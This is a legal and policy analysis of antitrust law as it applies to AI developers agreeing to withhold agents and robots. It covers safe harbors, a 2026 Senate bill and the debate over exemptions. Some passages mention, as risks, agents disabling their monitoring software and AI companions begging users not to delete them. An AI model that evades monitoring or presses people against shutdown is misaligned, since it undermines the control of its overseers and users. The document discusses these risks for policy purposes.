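A favorable business review letter from the Justice Department would make criminal charges very unlikely, but subscribers could still sue for treble damages. As Morrison Foerster points out, such a letter does not bind courts or private litigants. A judge might find the Department's reasoning persuasive, but plaintiffs could also get the complete contract from the public file and easily prove that there was an agreement.

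State attorneys general could also sue despite a federal letter. The Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026) describes them as taking a more assertive and independent role as federal priorities change. An attorney general who thinks federal enforcement has become too lenient is unlikely to be swayed by a federal letter. The Department of Justice also limits its letters to its own intentions under antitrust law, so they provide no protection under other federal laws or any state law.

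Foreign authorities are also free to act. If the developers withdrew an agent worldwide after receiving a business review letter, the European Commission could read the published file and open its own case. The developers would need a separate guidance letter from the Commission.

The developers would do best to seek clearance for each part of the redraft separately. Otherwise the agencies' doubts about withdrawing products could delay an answer on joint testing, which is much easier to approve. The table shows how each route would probably apply to each part.

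| Part of the redraft | Business review letter or FTC opinion | Notification under the 1984 Act, as amended | New guidance like the 2014 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the safety test together | Good prospects | Covered as joint research | Could cover it |
| Monthly inspections by an independent auditor | Good prospects if rivals see only the results | Doubtful for products already on sale, unless the auditor qualifies as a standards body; even then, only the auditor is protected | Could cover it, with rules on confidentiality |
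| Warning others about a type of failure | Good prospects; closest to the CyberPoint letter | Covered if the warning is part of the joint research | The best fit |
| Announcing a breach and withdrawing a certificate | Reasonable prospects if the test is objective and open to all | Protects only the auditor, if it qualifies as a standards body | Could set conditions for fair procedures |
| Stopping sales of products that fail | Uncertain; the agency may decline to answer or say that it would sue | Excluded | Unlikely to cover it |
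| The original ban on all agents and robots, for comparison | Very poor prospects | Excluded | Would not cover it |

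## What a statutory safe harbor would protect

Federal officials can promise the four developers not to sue, but only Congress can also stop subscribers and state attorneys general from suing. Congress would do this with a statutory safe harbor, a law that protects defined conduct from antitrust liability or reduces what firms may owe. For example, the Capper-Volstead Act (1922) lets farmers market their produce together, and the Sports Broadcasting Act (1961) lets professional leagues sell television rights as a package. Because both laws cover joint selling, the closest precedent for an agreement to withhold capabilities is instead a law about violence on television.

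### Violence on television

From 1952 the National Association of Broadcasters ran a code of conduct for television stations that covered violence and other program content and also limited advertising. One rule stopped a company from promoting two separate products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), a federal judge in Washington held that this rule was illegal per se because it made some advertisers buy more airtime than they wanted. He left the code's limits on advertising minutes and interruptions for trial, but the association settled and dropped the whole code in 1983.

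Although the ruling did not concern violence, broadcasters became wary of discussing program standards together, and the Los Angeles Times' *First Off* (1989) said that such discussions would violate the Sherman Act. Senator Paul Simon of Illinois proposed an exemption to remove that obstacle. The House approved one by 399 votes to 18 in August 1989. The Senate's version would also have let the industry discuss drug use and sexually explicit material.

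The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 let networks, stations, cable companies and program makers agree on voluntary guidelines to reduce the harm from violent programs, according to its text in Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017). The antitrust exemption covered only violence, did not protect boycotts, and lasted for three years from December 1, 1990.

ABC, CBS and NBC took two of those years to publish joint standards. In June 1993 they agreed to broadcast warnings before violent programs, and the Association of Independent Television Stations (1993) adopted its own guidelines and parental advisories that month. By January 1994 the four broadcast networks and the major cable networks had endorsed independent monitoring, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Networks endorse 'violence monitor,' apparently dodging federal regulation* (1994). An aide to Simon said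 the senator would oppose further legislation once the monitoring was in place. In 1996 Congress nevertheless required new television sets to contain a chip that lets parents block programs.

When the exemption was about to expire, the independent stations asked the Justice Department whether they could continue. The department replied in *Department of Justice Will Not Challenge Extension of Voluntary Program* that it would not object. Each station still chose its own programs, so the guidelines may never have needed an exemption. The 1990 act may have mattered mainly because it reassured the stations' lawyers.

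The act shows that Congress will sometimes exempt competitors who pursue a social aim, which American courts refuse to do on their own. But it is a weak precedent for the model agreement, because it covered only voluntary guidelines. A similar law would have let AI developers agree on when an agent should ask a person before acting, but would not have let them bind one another to sell no agents.

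### Cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 uses a different design. Companies do not violate antitrust law under the act when they exchange signs of a cyberattack or ways to defend against one, or help each other prevent, investigate or limit an attack. For example, a bank can send a rival the address of a server that is attacking them both. The act does not protect price fixing, dividing markets, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

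Congress enacted the exemption for ten years and has struggled to renew it. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* explains that it expired on September 30, 2025, and returned on November 12 in the law that reopened the federal government. It expired again on January 30, 2026. Four days later, the president signed an extension to September 30, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). As of December 5, the exemption was due to expire on December 11, the new date set by a stopgap funding bill that DiMolfetta (2026) reported on in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

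Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). They hope to include the extension in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026), and the standoff has lasted more than a year.

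A company can stop sharing attack data for six weeks while Congress debates. But if an exemption for AI developers lapsed in the second year of a five-year agreement, the developers would have to put their agents back on sale or continue the agreement without antitrust protection.

### The six risks in the 2026 bill

On July 23, 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House, and each chamber referred its version to its Judiciary Committee.

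The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defense against China. Their chief concern was distillation, in which a company trains a model on answers collected from another company's model. According to a summary by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

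Sharing information about those accounts may not be enough. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors helped develop the proposal, explains why developers might also need to limit releases together. If one American company restricts a new model to trusted customers, a Chinese lab can copy a comparable model from another company. Coordinating the restrictions would prevent this but could look like an output restriction. The bill therefore protects joint delays in releasing models as well as information sharing.

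Either kind of cooperation must address a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", which means the potential for AI to do one of six things.

| Covered risk | Example with an agent |
|---|---|
| Be stolen, distilled, weaponized, trained, developed or deployed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security | A Chinese lab copies an American agent and a military unit uses the copy |
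| Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | An agent writes software that breaks into hospital networks |
| Disrupt critical infrastructure, or make operators lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security, public health or safety | An agent that helps run a power grid shuts part of it down |
| Substantially reduce the ability of people with authority over the AI to monitor, control or switch it off | The office agent disables its monitoring software |
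| Improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above | An agent designs a successor that nobody can control |
| Be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above, or that benefits one of the four countries | An outsider steals the files that make up the model |

The fourth and fifth risks need not involve China. They closely match Anthropic's warning about losing control of AI that builds its own successors.

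### Notice, proof and injunctions

Developers could agree to reduce a covered risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Before starting, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't have to wait for a reply, so they could act on the day they discovered a dangerous model, whereas a business review letter takes months.

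The department would also have to keep the notice confidential and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Customers who lost an office agent might never learn that its developer had notified the government of an agreement to withdraw it, although developers would probably have to produce the notice if they relied on it in court.

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so defendants must show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. The bill allows other purposes to account for no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action. Because courts usually consider such a defense after a complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, developers could still face discovery and a trial. If they failed to prove the defense, they would owe treble damages, as they would without the exemption.

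A developer that met the burden would be strongly protected. The bill uses the 2015 act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state antitrust laws consistent with the federal ones, so neither subscribers nor state attorneys general could win damages. The U.S. Attorney General could obtain an injunction only by showing that the agreement was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall, for example because customers would replace American agents with Chinese ones that were easier to weaponize. Showing that the agreement raised prices or reduced the number of products would not be enough. The safe harbor would not affect a case under Article 101 in Europe.

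The bill has a gap that its sponsors may not have intended. Its list of conduct that remains illegal, including price fixing and boycotts, applies only to the protection for information and assistance, not to the protection for delay. Price fixing would still be unprotected, because a firm that fixes prices is not acting exclusively to reduce a security risk. A boycott might be protected. The bill doesn't confine the protection to limits on the developers' own products, so if the four developers asked chip suppliers to cut off a rival whose agents they considered dangerous, they could say that they were limiting the development of AI to reduce a covered risk.

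The list also omits customer lists and future competitive plans, which the 2015 act it is modeled on includes. Omitting future plans makes sense because developers have to discuss them to coordinate a delay. But the shorter list also lets developers learn more about one another than banks can under the cybersecurity exemption, as long as the developers use the information to address a covered risk and have reasonable internal controls on other uses.

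### From a draft to the defense bill

The proposal became more generous over time. Felstead describes a May 2025 draft, the "Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act", from the Law Reform Institute, whose members include the Just Security authors. The draft would have protected exchanges of information and assistance but did not mention delay. It would have shielded developers from damages, but the Justice Department and the FTC could still have obtained injunctions against any anticompetitive conduct that the exemption covered.

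On July 13, 2026, ten days before they introduced their bill, Schiff and Banks submitted a similar text as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill. The amendment, as printed in the Congressional Record, would have protected exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating delay strategies. The later bill would protect firms that "coordinate or enter into agreements". Under the amendment, four developers could have discussed how to hold back a model, but their claim to protection would have been weaker when they carried out the plan.

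The amendment did not come to a vote that day. Gold (2026) reported on September 17, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had not moved beyond the Armed Services Committee. In early December Congress was still working on the bill, and no exemption for AI developers had become law. An exemption passed later would probably not help the defendants in *Buist*, because they could hardly have sent the required notice before their statements in September.

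### Amending the research-venture statute

Felstead has proposed a more modest change, to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. That statute does not protect agreements that restrict output. Congress could make an exception for development pauses if developers can show that the pauses are linked to reducing a risk and agree on them through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". A newly discovered vulnerability in a model could trigger such a pause.

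The exception would give developers less protection than the 2026 bill would. A court would have to apply the rule of reason to their pause, but they could still lose, because the engineers' case prevents judges from counting safety as a benefit. If they lost, they would owe only single damages, provided they had notified the government. The exception would work much better if Congress also told judges to weigh the reduction in risk.

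Felstead's exception would, however, be harder to abuse than the Senate bill, which doesn't require an agreement to be transparent or to end by any date, and has no expiry date itself. The original model agreement would not qualify under the exception, because it has no specific trigger and no review before its five years are over. The redraft, which begins with a failed test and lapses after one year, would fit well.

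### The model agreement with a safety motive

Suppose the Senate bill becomes law and the four developers notify the Justice Department of the original agreement. They fear the fourth risk, that agents will escape human control. The word "potential" means they don't have to show that any particular agent has misbehaved. They could cite tests in which similar systems disabled their monitoring and argue that any AI that works unattended for days might do the same.

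The ban on robots is much harder to connect with a covered risk. A household robot could badly injure a child by falling on them, but ordinary physical injury is not among the six risks. To pose a covered risk, a robot would have to resist its owner's commands, damage critical infrastructure or present one of the other listed dangers. A factory arm that repeats the same movement all day is unlikely to do any of these.

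Under the exclusive-purpose test, including products with no plausible link to a covered risk could leave the whole agreement unprotected. If the developers withdraw 20 products between them and eight are robots with no such link, 40% of the withdrawals serve some other purpose, and a judge would probably not call that insubstantial. The bill doesn't provide for saving the valid part of an agreement, so the developers should put agents and robots in separate contracts and send separate notices.

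The other difficulty is that an agreement can save the firms money. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm saves $6 billion a year on research, or 30% of its spending. The exemption depends on the agreement's purpose, so a firm can still qualify if the saving was only a side effect. But the firm has to prove that, which would be very hard if its executives had mixed motives. In the market where buyers care a lot about the features, it can point out that its profit fell by $2 billion. In the market where buyers have nowhere else to go, its profit rose by $3 billion, and a board paper that listed the savings as a reason to sign could defeat the exemption.

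The text leaves open what happens if only one of the four had such a paper. It requires each firm that claims the exemption to prove the purpose of its own actions, which suggests that the other three could still succeed. But it protects only agreements "for the exclusive purpose" of reducing covered risks, and a judge might decide that an agreement with one insincere member doesn't meet that standard.

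The bill would protect the redrafted agreement much better. The agreement's tests for resisting shutdown and disabling monitoring match the fourth risk almost exactly, and only products that fail have to leave the market. The developers could share a warning under the bill's protection for information and withdraw the failed products under its protection for delay. They would have to change the robot test, which currently checks whether a robot stops near people. The bill would cover a test of whether the robot stops when a person orders it to.

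### The model agreement with an AI-welfare motive

Suppose the developers sign the same agreement because they don't want to make beings that might suffer or deserve rights. None of the six risks covers this, because each involves weapons, infrastructure, foreign adversaries or human control of AI, and an AI system could suffer without posing any of them.

The developers could try to rely on the fourth risk. An AI companion that begs its user not to delete it may reduce the user's ability to switch it off, particularly if the user believes it is conscious. A developer who removed agency to prevent such manipulation might well qualify, but that developer would be worried about human control. Someone with the moral motive worries that deleting the companion could be wrong, whereas the bill treats an obstacle to deleting it as the danger. Developers who described their concern for AI welfare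 as a concern about control would also find it hard to prove good faith.

Adding the moral motive to a safety motive would weaken the developers' position. If the preamble gave both reasons equal weight, half of the stated purpose would fall outside the bill. A firm that also wanted to avoid harming a possible mind would fail the exclusive-purpose test, just as a firm that also wanted to save money would. Lawyers would therefore advise the developers to leave the moral reason out of the contract, but that would not help if emails showed that it had persuaded the board.

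### Whether a renunciation is a delay

A delay postpones something that the parties expect to happen. A developer that planned to release its household robot next year, but holds it back until the agreement ends, has delayed it. The office agent is already on sale, so withdrawing it is not a delay in the ordinary sense. For that, the developers would have to rely on the words "otherwise limiting", which apply to the use and deployment of AI as well as its release.

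Those words might also cover a permanent promise. The notice must describe the "scope of the proposed restriction", a ban is a restriction, and the text sets no maximum length. But plaintiffs could argue that a general phrase after a specific word takes its meaning from that word, so "otherwise limiting" means temporary measures similar to a delay. The Supreme Court also reads antitrust exemptions narrowly, as it confirmed in *Group Life & Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979). The examples in Just Security are all temporary or partial, such as restricting a new model to trusted partners at first or giving the government more than 30 days to examine it.

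A five-year agreement would probably survive this argument about wording more easily than a permanent one, but both could fail later if they stopped serving their purpose. If researchers found a reliable way to control agents in the second year of a five-year agreement, the remaining three years would no longer reduce the risk described in the notice. A developer that knew this and continued the agreement would struggle to prove an exclusive purpose from then on. The moral motive lasts longer, because the science of consciousness may stay unsettled for decades, but the bill doesn't recognize that motive.

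### Clauses for a renunciation

Congress would have to write a different safe harbor if it wanted to protect a renunciation for either reason. The law would need at least these clauses:

1. *A moral purpose.* The covered purposes would include avoiding the creation of AI systems whose moral status nobody can determine.
2. *Mixed motives.* Firms could combine safety and moral purposes. They would have to prove that they would have signed even if the agreement had saved them no money, which is a fairer test than exclusive purpose and still catches a cartel.
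3. *A defined feature.* The notice would describe the feature in terms that an inspector can check and explain why a narrower promise would not be enough. The factory arm would probably stay on sale.
4. *Permanence with review.* The law would expressly cover a promise never to sell a product, including one already on the market. Protection would end every two years unless the firms filed new evidence, and any firm could leave.
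5. *A public notice.* Customers could read the notice, without its trade secrets, and comment on it. The Justice Department would have to approve or reject the agreement by a deadline.
6. *Freedom for outsiders.* The ban on boycotts would apply to agreements about products as well as exchanges of information.
7. *Limited damages for honest mistakes.* Firms that followed their notice in good faith would owe single damages if a court later found that the exemption did not apply.
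8. *Protection after expiry.* If Congress let the law lapse, agreements already approved would stay protected until their next review.

The first clause would be the hardest to write because no test can establish whether an agent is conscious, whereas a court can investigate whether an agent disabled its monitoring. Congress could instead require only that informed experts reasonably disagree about whether a system is conscious, and name agency and embodiment as features that contribute to the doubt. Plaintiffs would reply that a system without either feature could still have most of the indicators on Butlin and colleagues' list. The developers would then have to explain why customers should lose agents and robots under an agreement that might not settle whether the remaining systems have moral status.

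## The dispute over giving AI developers an exemption

The case for Congress to grant an exemption depends partly on whether fear of antitrust suits keeps AI companies from working together on safety. Supporters say it does. Opponents point to work the companies already do together, and many doubt that the companies would use wider permission well.

### Evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation

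The most specific evidence comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 and that now includes Amazon and Meta. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, has testified about distillation, the form of model copying that most worries the sponsors of the 2026 Senate bill. Just Security quotes him as saying that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

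This caution can make distillation harder to detect, because no single company has all the information. A foreign lab that splits its requests among three American developers may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. According to Meserole, American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and distillation has helped cut that lead to between four and six months.

The other evidence is more general. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have called for government action in terms that suggest antitrust law hinders them. Employees of some leading developers say off the record that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they don't cooperate more. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would be unlikely to let ordinary employees of rival companies cooperate to any significant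 extent.

### Cooperation without an exemption

That prediction was too pessimistic in at least one case. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could examine the underlying model. They did this without a safe harbor, about eight months after the agencies had withdrawn their collaboration guidelines. But a lawyer could approve this project fairly easily, because the models were already on sale and neither company promised to change what it sold.

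The two companies' relationship had limits besides antitrust law. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing the team of breaking the terms of service.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. This is consistent with Meserole's testimony that members discussed detection cautiously and did not discuss countermeasures at all. Their lawyers may have allowed only the first because the law is stricter about countermeasures. A list of suspicious network addresses resembles the cyberattack data that the agencies approved of sharing in 2014, whereas a joint decision to refuse certain customers could be a boycott.

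OpenAI has since gone further, at least in public. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported Lehane's remark that OpenAI had been working with the other two companies for several weeks. He made it a day after Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption. OpenAI's lawyers presumably believe that some joint safety work is already lawful. But the *Buist* plaintiffs sued within days, which gives other companies' lawyers a new reason for caution, even if the suit fails.

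### What interested witnesses can show

The Forum's members would benefit from an exemption, so their testimony deserves somewhat less weight. Meserole runs the organization and any member could contradict him, so he is a good source on whether the members had a particular conversation. He is less reliable on why they didn't have it, because a company that would rather not share its data can blame antitrust law without consequences.

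Rivalry and legal caution both discourage cooperation on most safety work, and an outsider cannot easily separate their effects. Distillation is a useful case because rivalry is a less convincing explanation there. Developers lose money when someone copies their models, so they have a commercial reason to work together against it. Just Security calls antitrust fears a central factor but accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also contribute.

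Testimony that AI developers fear antitrust liability does not show that the fear is justified, because an overcautious lawyer can stop a lawful project. Guidance from the antitrust agencies could correct a mistaken fear, but only Congress could remove a justified one.

Cybersecurity may offer better evidence. Banks and utilities lost their antitrust exemption for six weeks in 2025. If they sent one another fewer warnings during that time, the exemption probably made a difference, although the other legal protections in the same act also lapsed then. AI companies could also provide evidence by publishing a list of the joint projects their lawyers turned down, with trade secrets removed.

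### Whether the law forbids the cooperation

Whether AI developers need an exemption depends on what they want to do together. Miller is probably right that they already have considerable room to develop safety tests and share warnings. Amodei went further in his September essay, proposing that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He wanted Washington either to mediate the companies' safety conversations or to give narrow permission for them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*.

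Amodei is asking now because he thinks researchers could finally make good use of the time. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents and researchers could learn little from them about how agents go wrong. He believes an extra year or two of research with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

The best reply to the case for a narrow waiver is that a waiver covering only conversations would still leave the companies at legal risk if they carried out the slowdown they had discussed, and one that also covered the slowdown would no longer be narrow. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

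The Just Security article argues for legislation mainly on grounds of speed and certainty. A researcher who finds a flaw that could affect other companies' models may need to call a colleague at a rival the same day. A lawyer would first have to study the facts, and a startup may not be able to spare the time or money. Agency opinions are too slow for such calls and don't bind private plaintiffs or the states. After the agencies issued their cybersecurity statement in 2014, Congress took another 20 months to pass the exemption. The article argues that AI is moving too fast for a similar wait.

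These are good reasons to protect the researcher's phone call, but weaker reasons to protect joint delays, which the 2026 Senate bill also covers. The article acknowledges that the cybersecurity law may not have greatly changed what antitrust law allowed, and says the law's main benefit was clarity. An exemption for joint delays would change much more, because a court might otherwise condemn outright an agreement to delay.

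Most of the evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation concerns information and communication, so supporters of an exemption need a separate argument for letting developers agree to delays. They argue that Chinese labs would copy whichever model is left unrestricted. This may well justify holding back a new model for a few months, but it is hard to see how it could justify a permanent ban on a kind of product.

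Most of the antitrust experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needed special protection. It described the most common view as opposing an exemption but supporting guidance. One expert trusted the rule of reason to deal with legitimate cooperation, and another suggested leaving safety to a standards body. One expected Congress to produce an incoherent law, and another thought agencies could correct outdated guidance more easily than Congress could correct a statute. At least one respondent was open to an exemption.

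The Chamber published selected answers without names or numbers, so readers cannot tell how large the majority was or whether any respondent advises an AI company. The answers are more useful as arguments than as a measure of expert opinion, but the arguments have two gaps. Guidance would not stop a private lawsuit, and experts who rely on the rule of reason assume a judge would apply it, which is doubtful for an agreement to withhold a product.

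The Justice Department has been noncommittal. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its Antitrust Division, said he was open to "creative solutions" and that officials should not be afraid to explore "nuanced new approaches to a new problem". According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he also stressed that the Division's core mission included "cracking down on unlawful collaborations", and declined to comment on the companies' work against distillation. Companies could infer from his remarks that the Division was willing to listen, but not which collaborations it considered unlawful.

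### Whether developers would abuse permission

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They instead propose a structure for safety talks to use "until real leadership arrives in Washington". The Trump administration calls the request "moat-digging", implying that the leading companies want to protect their position against newcomers.

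There are good grounds for suspicion. In the earlier example in which buyers had no other suppliers, each firm's profit rose from $10 billion to $13 billion when both dropped agents and robots. One of the Chamber's experts recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", as the makers of steel tubes did against their plastic competitor. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower pace.

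Amodei gave critics another argument when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones, but an agreement that prevents this may also protect the leading company from being overtaken.

Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August 2026, when critics accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would favor it. He replied that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026). In the same post, which the newsletter The Code reproduces, he said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cited SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic supported, which he said exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic's preferred form of pacing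 would likewise slow only the most capable models and leave other developers free to catch up.

This reply to the moat-digging charge is strong on pacing, because a leader that slows down while its competitors keep going gives up part of its lead. But the reply describes the version Anthropic prefers, and other companies that use an exemption might prefer a different one.

Felstead thinks that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation and that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry. But he rejects "a general dispensation from antitrust law" because the industry is already concentrated and enforcers have good reason to distrust agreements among competitors. He would support a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

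This approach avoids the need to decide whether Amodei or anyone else is sincere, but its weakness is that it depends on someone checking that the companies meet the conditions. Karpf doubts that the independent evaluators in Amodei's plan could do this. If they earned as much as the engineers around them, the money would probably come from people who had invested in the company. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed, and argues that the supervisors who work inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators could promise not to work for any developer for several years after leaving, but fewer good engineers would then want the job.

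### Whether developers or legislatures should decide

Some critics would object even if the companies were sincere. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but still considers it a mistake to let an industry shape its own regulation. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that companies warn of catastrophic products and then ask for their own regulator, an end to state AI laws and immunity from the laws against collusion. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, is similarly concerned about leaving decisions about the public interest to AI companies.

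Karpf wants the government to make more use of its existing powers. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, who has argued that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. But liability usually comes after the harm, and a company that could pay at most $100 billion in damages has no greater financial reason to avoid a $10 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one.

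Under an exemption, Congress would define the purposes that justify joint restraint, and the companies would choose what to hold back and when. Amodei's September proposal gave the government an even smaller role, since officials did not have to take part in the talks. One of the Chamber's experts instead wanted the government to regulate AI in advance because the major developers had already shown that their incentives were wrong.

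By November, Amodei was asking for more from the government, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies, and would also limit the speed of AI development. Such a law would answer much of Karpf's criticism, but Congress has not passed one. Supporters of an exemption can fairly say that companies need some lawful way to cooperate until it does. Hanley and Rao also want an interim measure, but they would offer companies structured talks without immunity.

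### Giving up a whole product type

None of the evidence that antitrust law deters AI developers from cooperating concerns an agreement to give up a capability, such as agents or robots. Meserole testified about copying, and the companies' lawyers worried about employees talking to rivals. Amodei isn't asking for permission to give up capabilities either. In his November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The law very probably forbids the model agreement, but there is little sign that the leading developers would sign it if Congress made it legal.

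The guidance that some experts prefer to an exemption would help these developers very little, because it would probably only confirm that the model agreement is unlawful.

The moat-digging charge also needs some adjustment, because a bare promise by four developers not to sell agents would help newcomers, who could sell them without facing their largest competitors. In the earlier two-firm example, buyers who care a lot about the features spend $8 billion a year less with each firm after both drop them. A newcomer with a good agent could compete for that $16 billion a year.

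The same figures show why the two firms would want to keep the newcomer out. If they persuaded chip suppliers not to serve it, buyers might have to return to the plainer products. Each firm's profit could then rise from $8 billion to as much as $13 billion, which is what it would earn in a market without other suppliers. Even a firm that signed only because it feared agents would still gain up to $5 billion a year by shutting out everyone else who wanted to sell them. It could also argue, correctly, that the agreement would not keep agents off the market if newcomers could sell them.

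Amodei's defense of pacing does not work for agreements based on agents' uncertain moral status. He can exempt smaller developers because their models are less capable and, if danger grows with capability, less dangerous. A developer worried about safety might similarly exempt weak agents. But a developer who objects to agents because nobody knows whether they have moral status has no reason to exempt a startup's agents, since their status is just as uncertain. That developer has to choose between an agreement that leaves agents on sale and one that forces newcomers to give them up too.

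Who decides also matters more for a renunciation than for a short delay. A customer who waits three months for a safer agent loses relatively little and may be glad of the result. But under the model agreement, executives at four companies would settle a disputed moral question for customers who may disagree with them. Those customers could not vote the executives out, nor could they buy an agent from anyone else if the companies also managed to exclude newcomers.

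## Replacing the private agreement with a legal ban

If a legislature banned the same products, the four developers would not need a contract or an exemption for one. The developers with the other 20% of sales would have to comply too, and elected representatives would make the decision for customers. American antitrust law lets competitors jointly ask for a ban, even if they expect to profit from it. But it does not protect them if they jointly stop selling the products before the ban becomes law, or because an official privately encouraged them to.

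### Binding laws and friendly officials

Felstead writes that complying with a binding mandate is "plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". Section 1 requires an agreement, and a firm that drops a product because the law forbids it has not agreed with anyone. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected landlords' argument that a city's rent controls amounted to price fixing, holding that a restraint the government alone imposes does not become joint action just because many people have to obey it.

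This protection covers only what the law requires. If a statute required agents to ask a person before spending money, developers could not agree that agents would also ask before sending email. They also could not agree to stop at the statute's minimum, as the German carmakers did with exhaust cleaning.

Encouragement from government officials does not exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In the 1930s, independent refiners in the Midwest were selling surplus gasoline cheaply, and the major oil companies arranged to buy it to raise prices. The companies wanted to show that federal officials had known about the buying programs and encouraged them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld their convictions. Congress had created a procedure for exempting industry programs, and the companies had not used it. The Court said it would make no difference if officials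 had known of the buying programs and "winked at them or tacitly approved them".

This is a practical problem for AI developers, because much of American AI policy consists of requests and voluntary accords. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A developer can hire an auditor without antitrust risk, because it remains free to sell what it likes. If the same body privately urged the four developers to withdraw their agents and they agreed to do it together, they would be in much the same position as the oil companies.

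### Asking for a ban together

In the 1950s, a group of railroads paid for a publicity campaign against competing long-distance truckers. They helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks, and they disguised some of their material as the work of independent groups. The truckers sued. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly seeking a law, whatever their motive. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this to joint lobbying of executive officials, even when it is "intended to eliminate competition".

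Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, the four developers could write a bill banning agents and robots, pay for advertisements supporting it and testify for it together without violating antitrust law. This would be true whether they feared the products or wanted to save on research. The July 2026 letter from AI company employees is a petition of this kind. Rep. Whitesides's office cites the letter's request for government help when promoting his Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, track how far AI systems do AI research on their own.

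The protection has several limits:

- *Withholding products to get a law.* The Washington defense lawyers who refused new cases until the city raised their fees were also seeking legislation. The Supreme Court held that *Noerr* protects competitors from liability for the effects of a law they obtain, but not for a boycott they use to obtain it. Developers therefore could not jointly take agents off the market until Congress acted.
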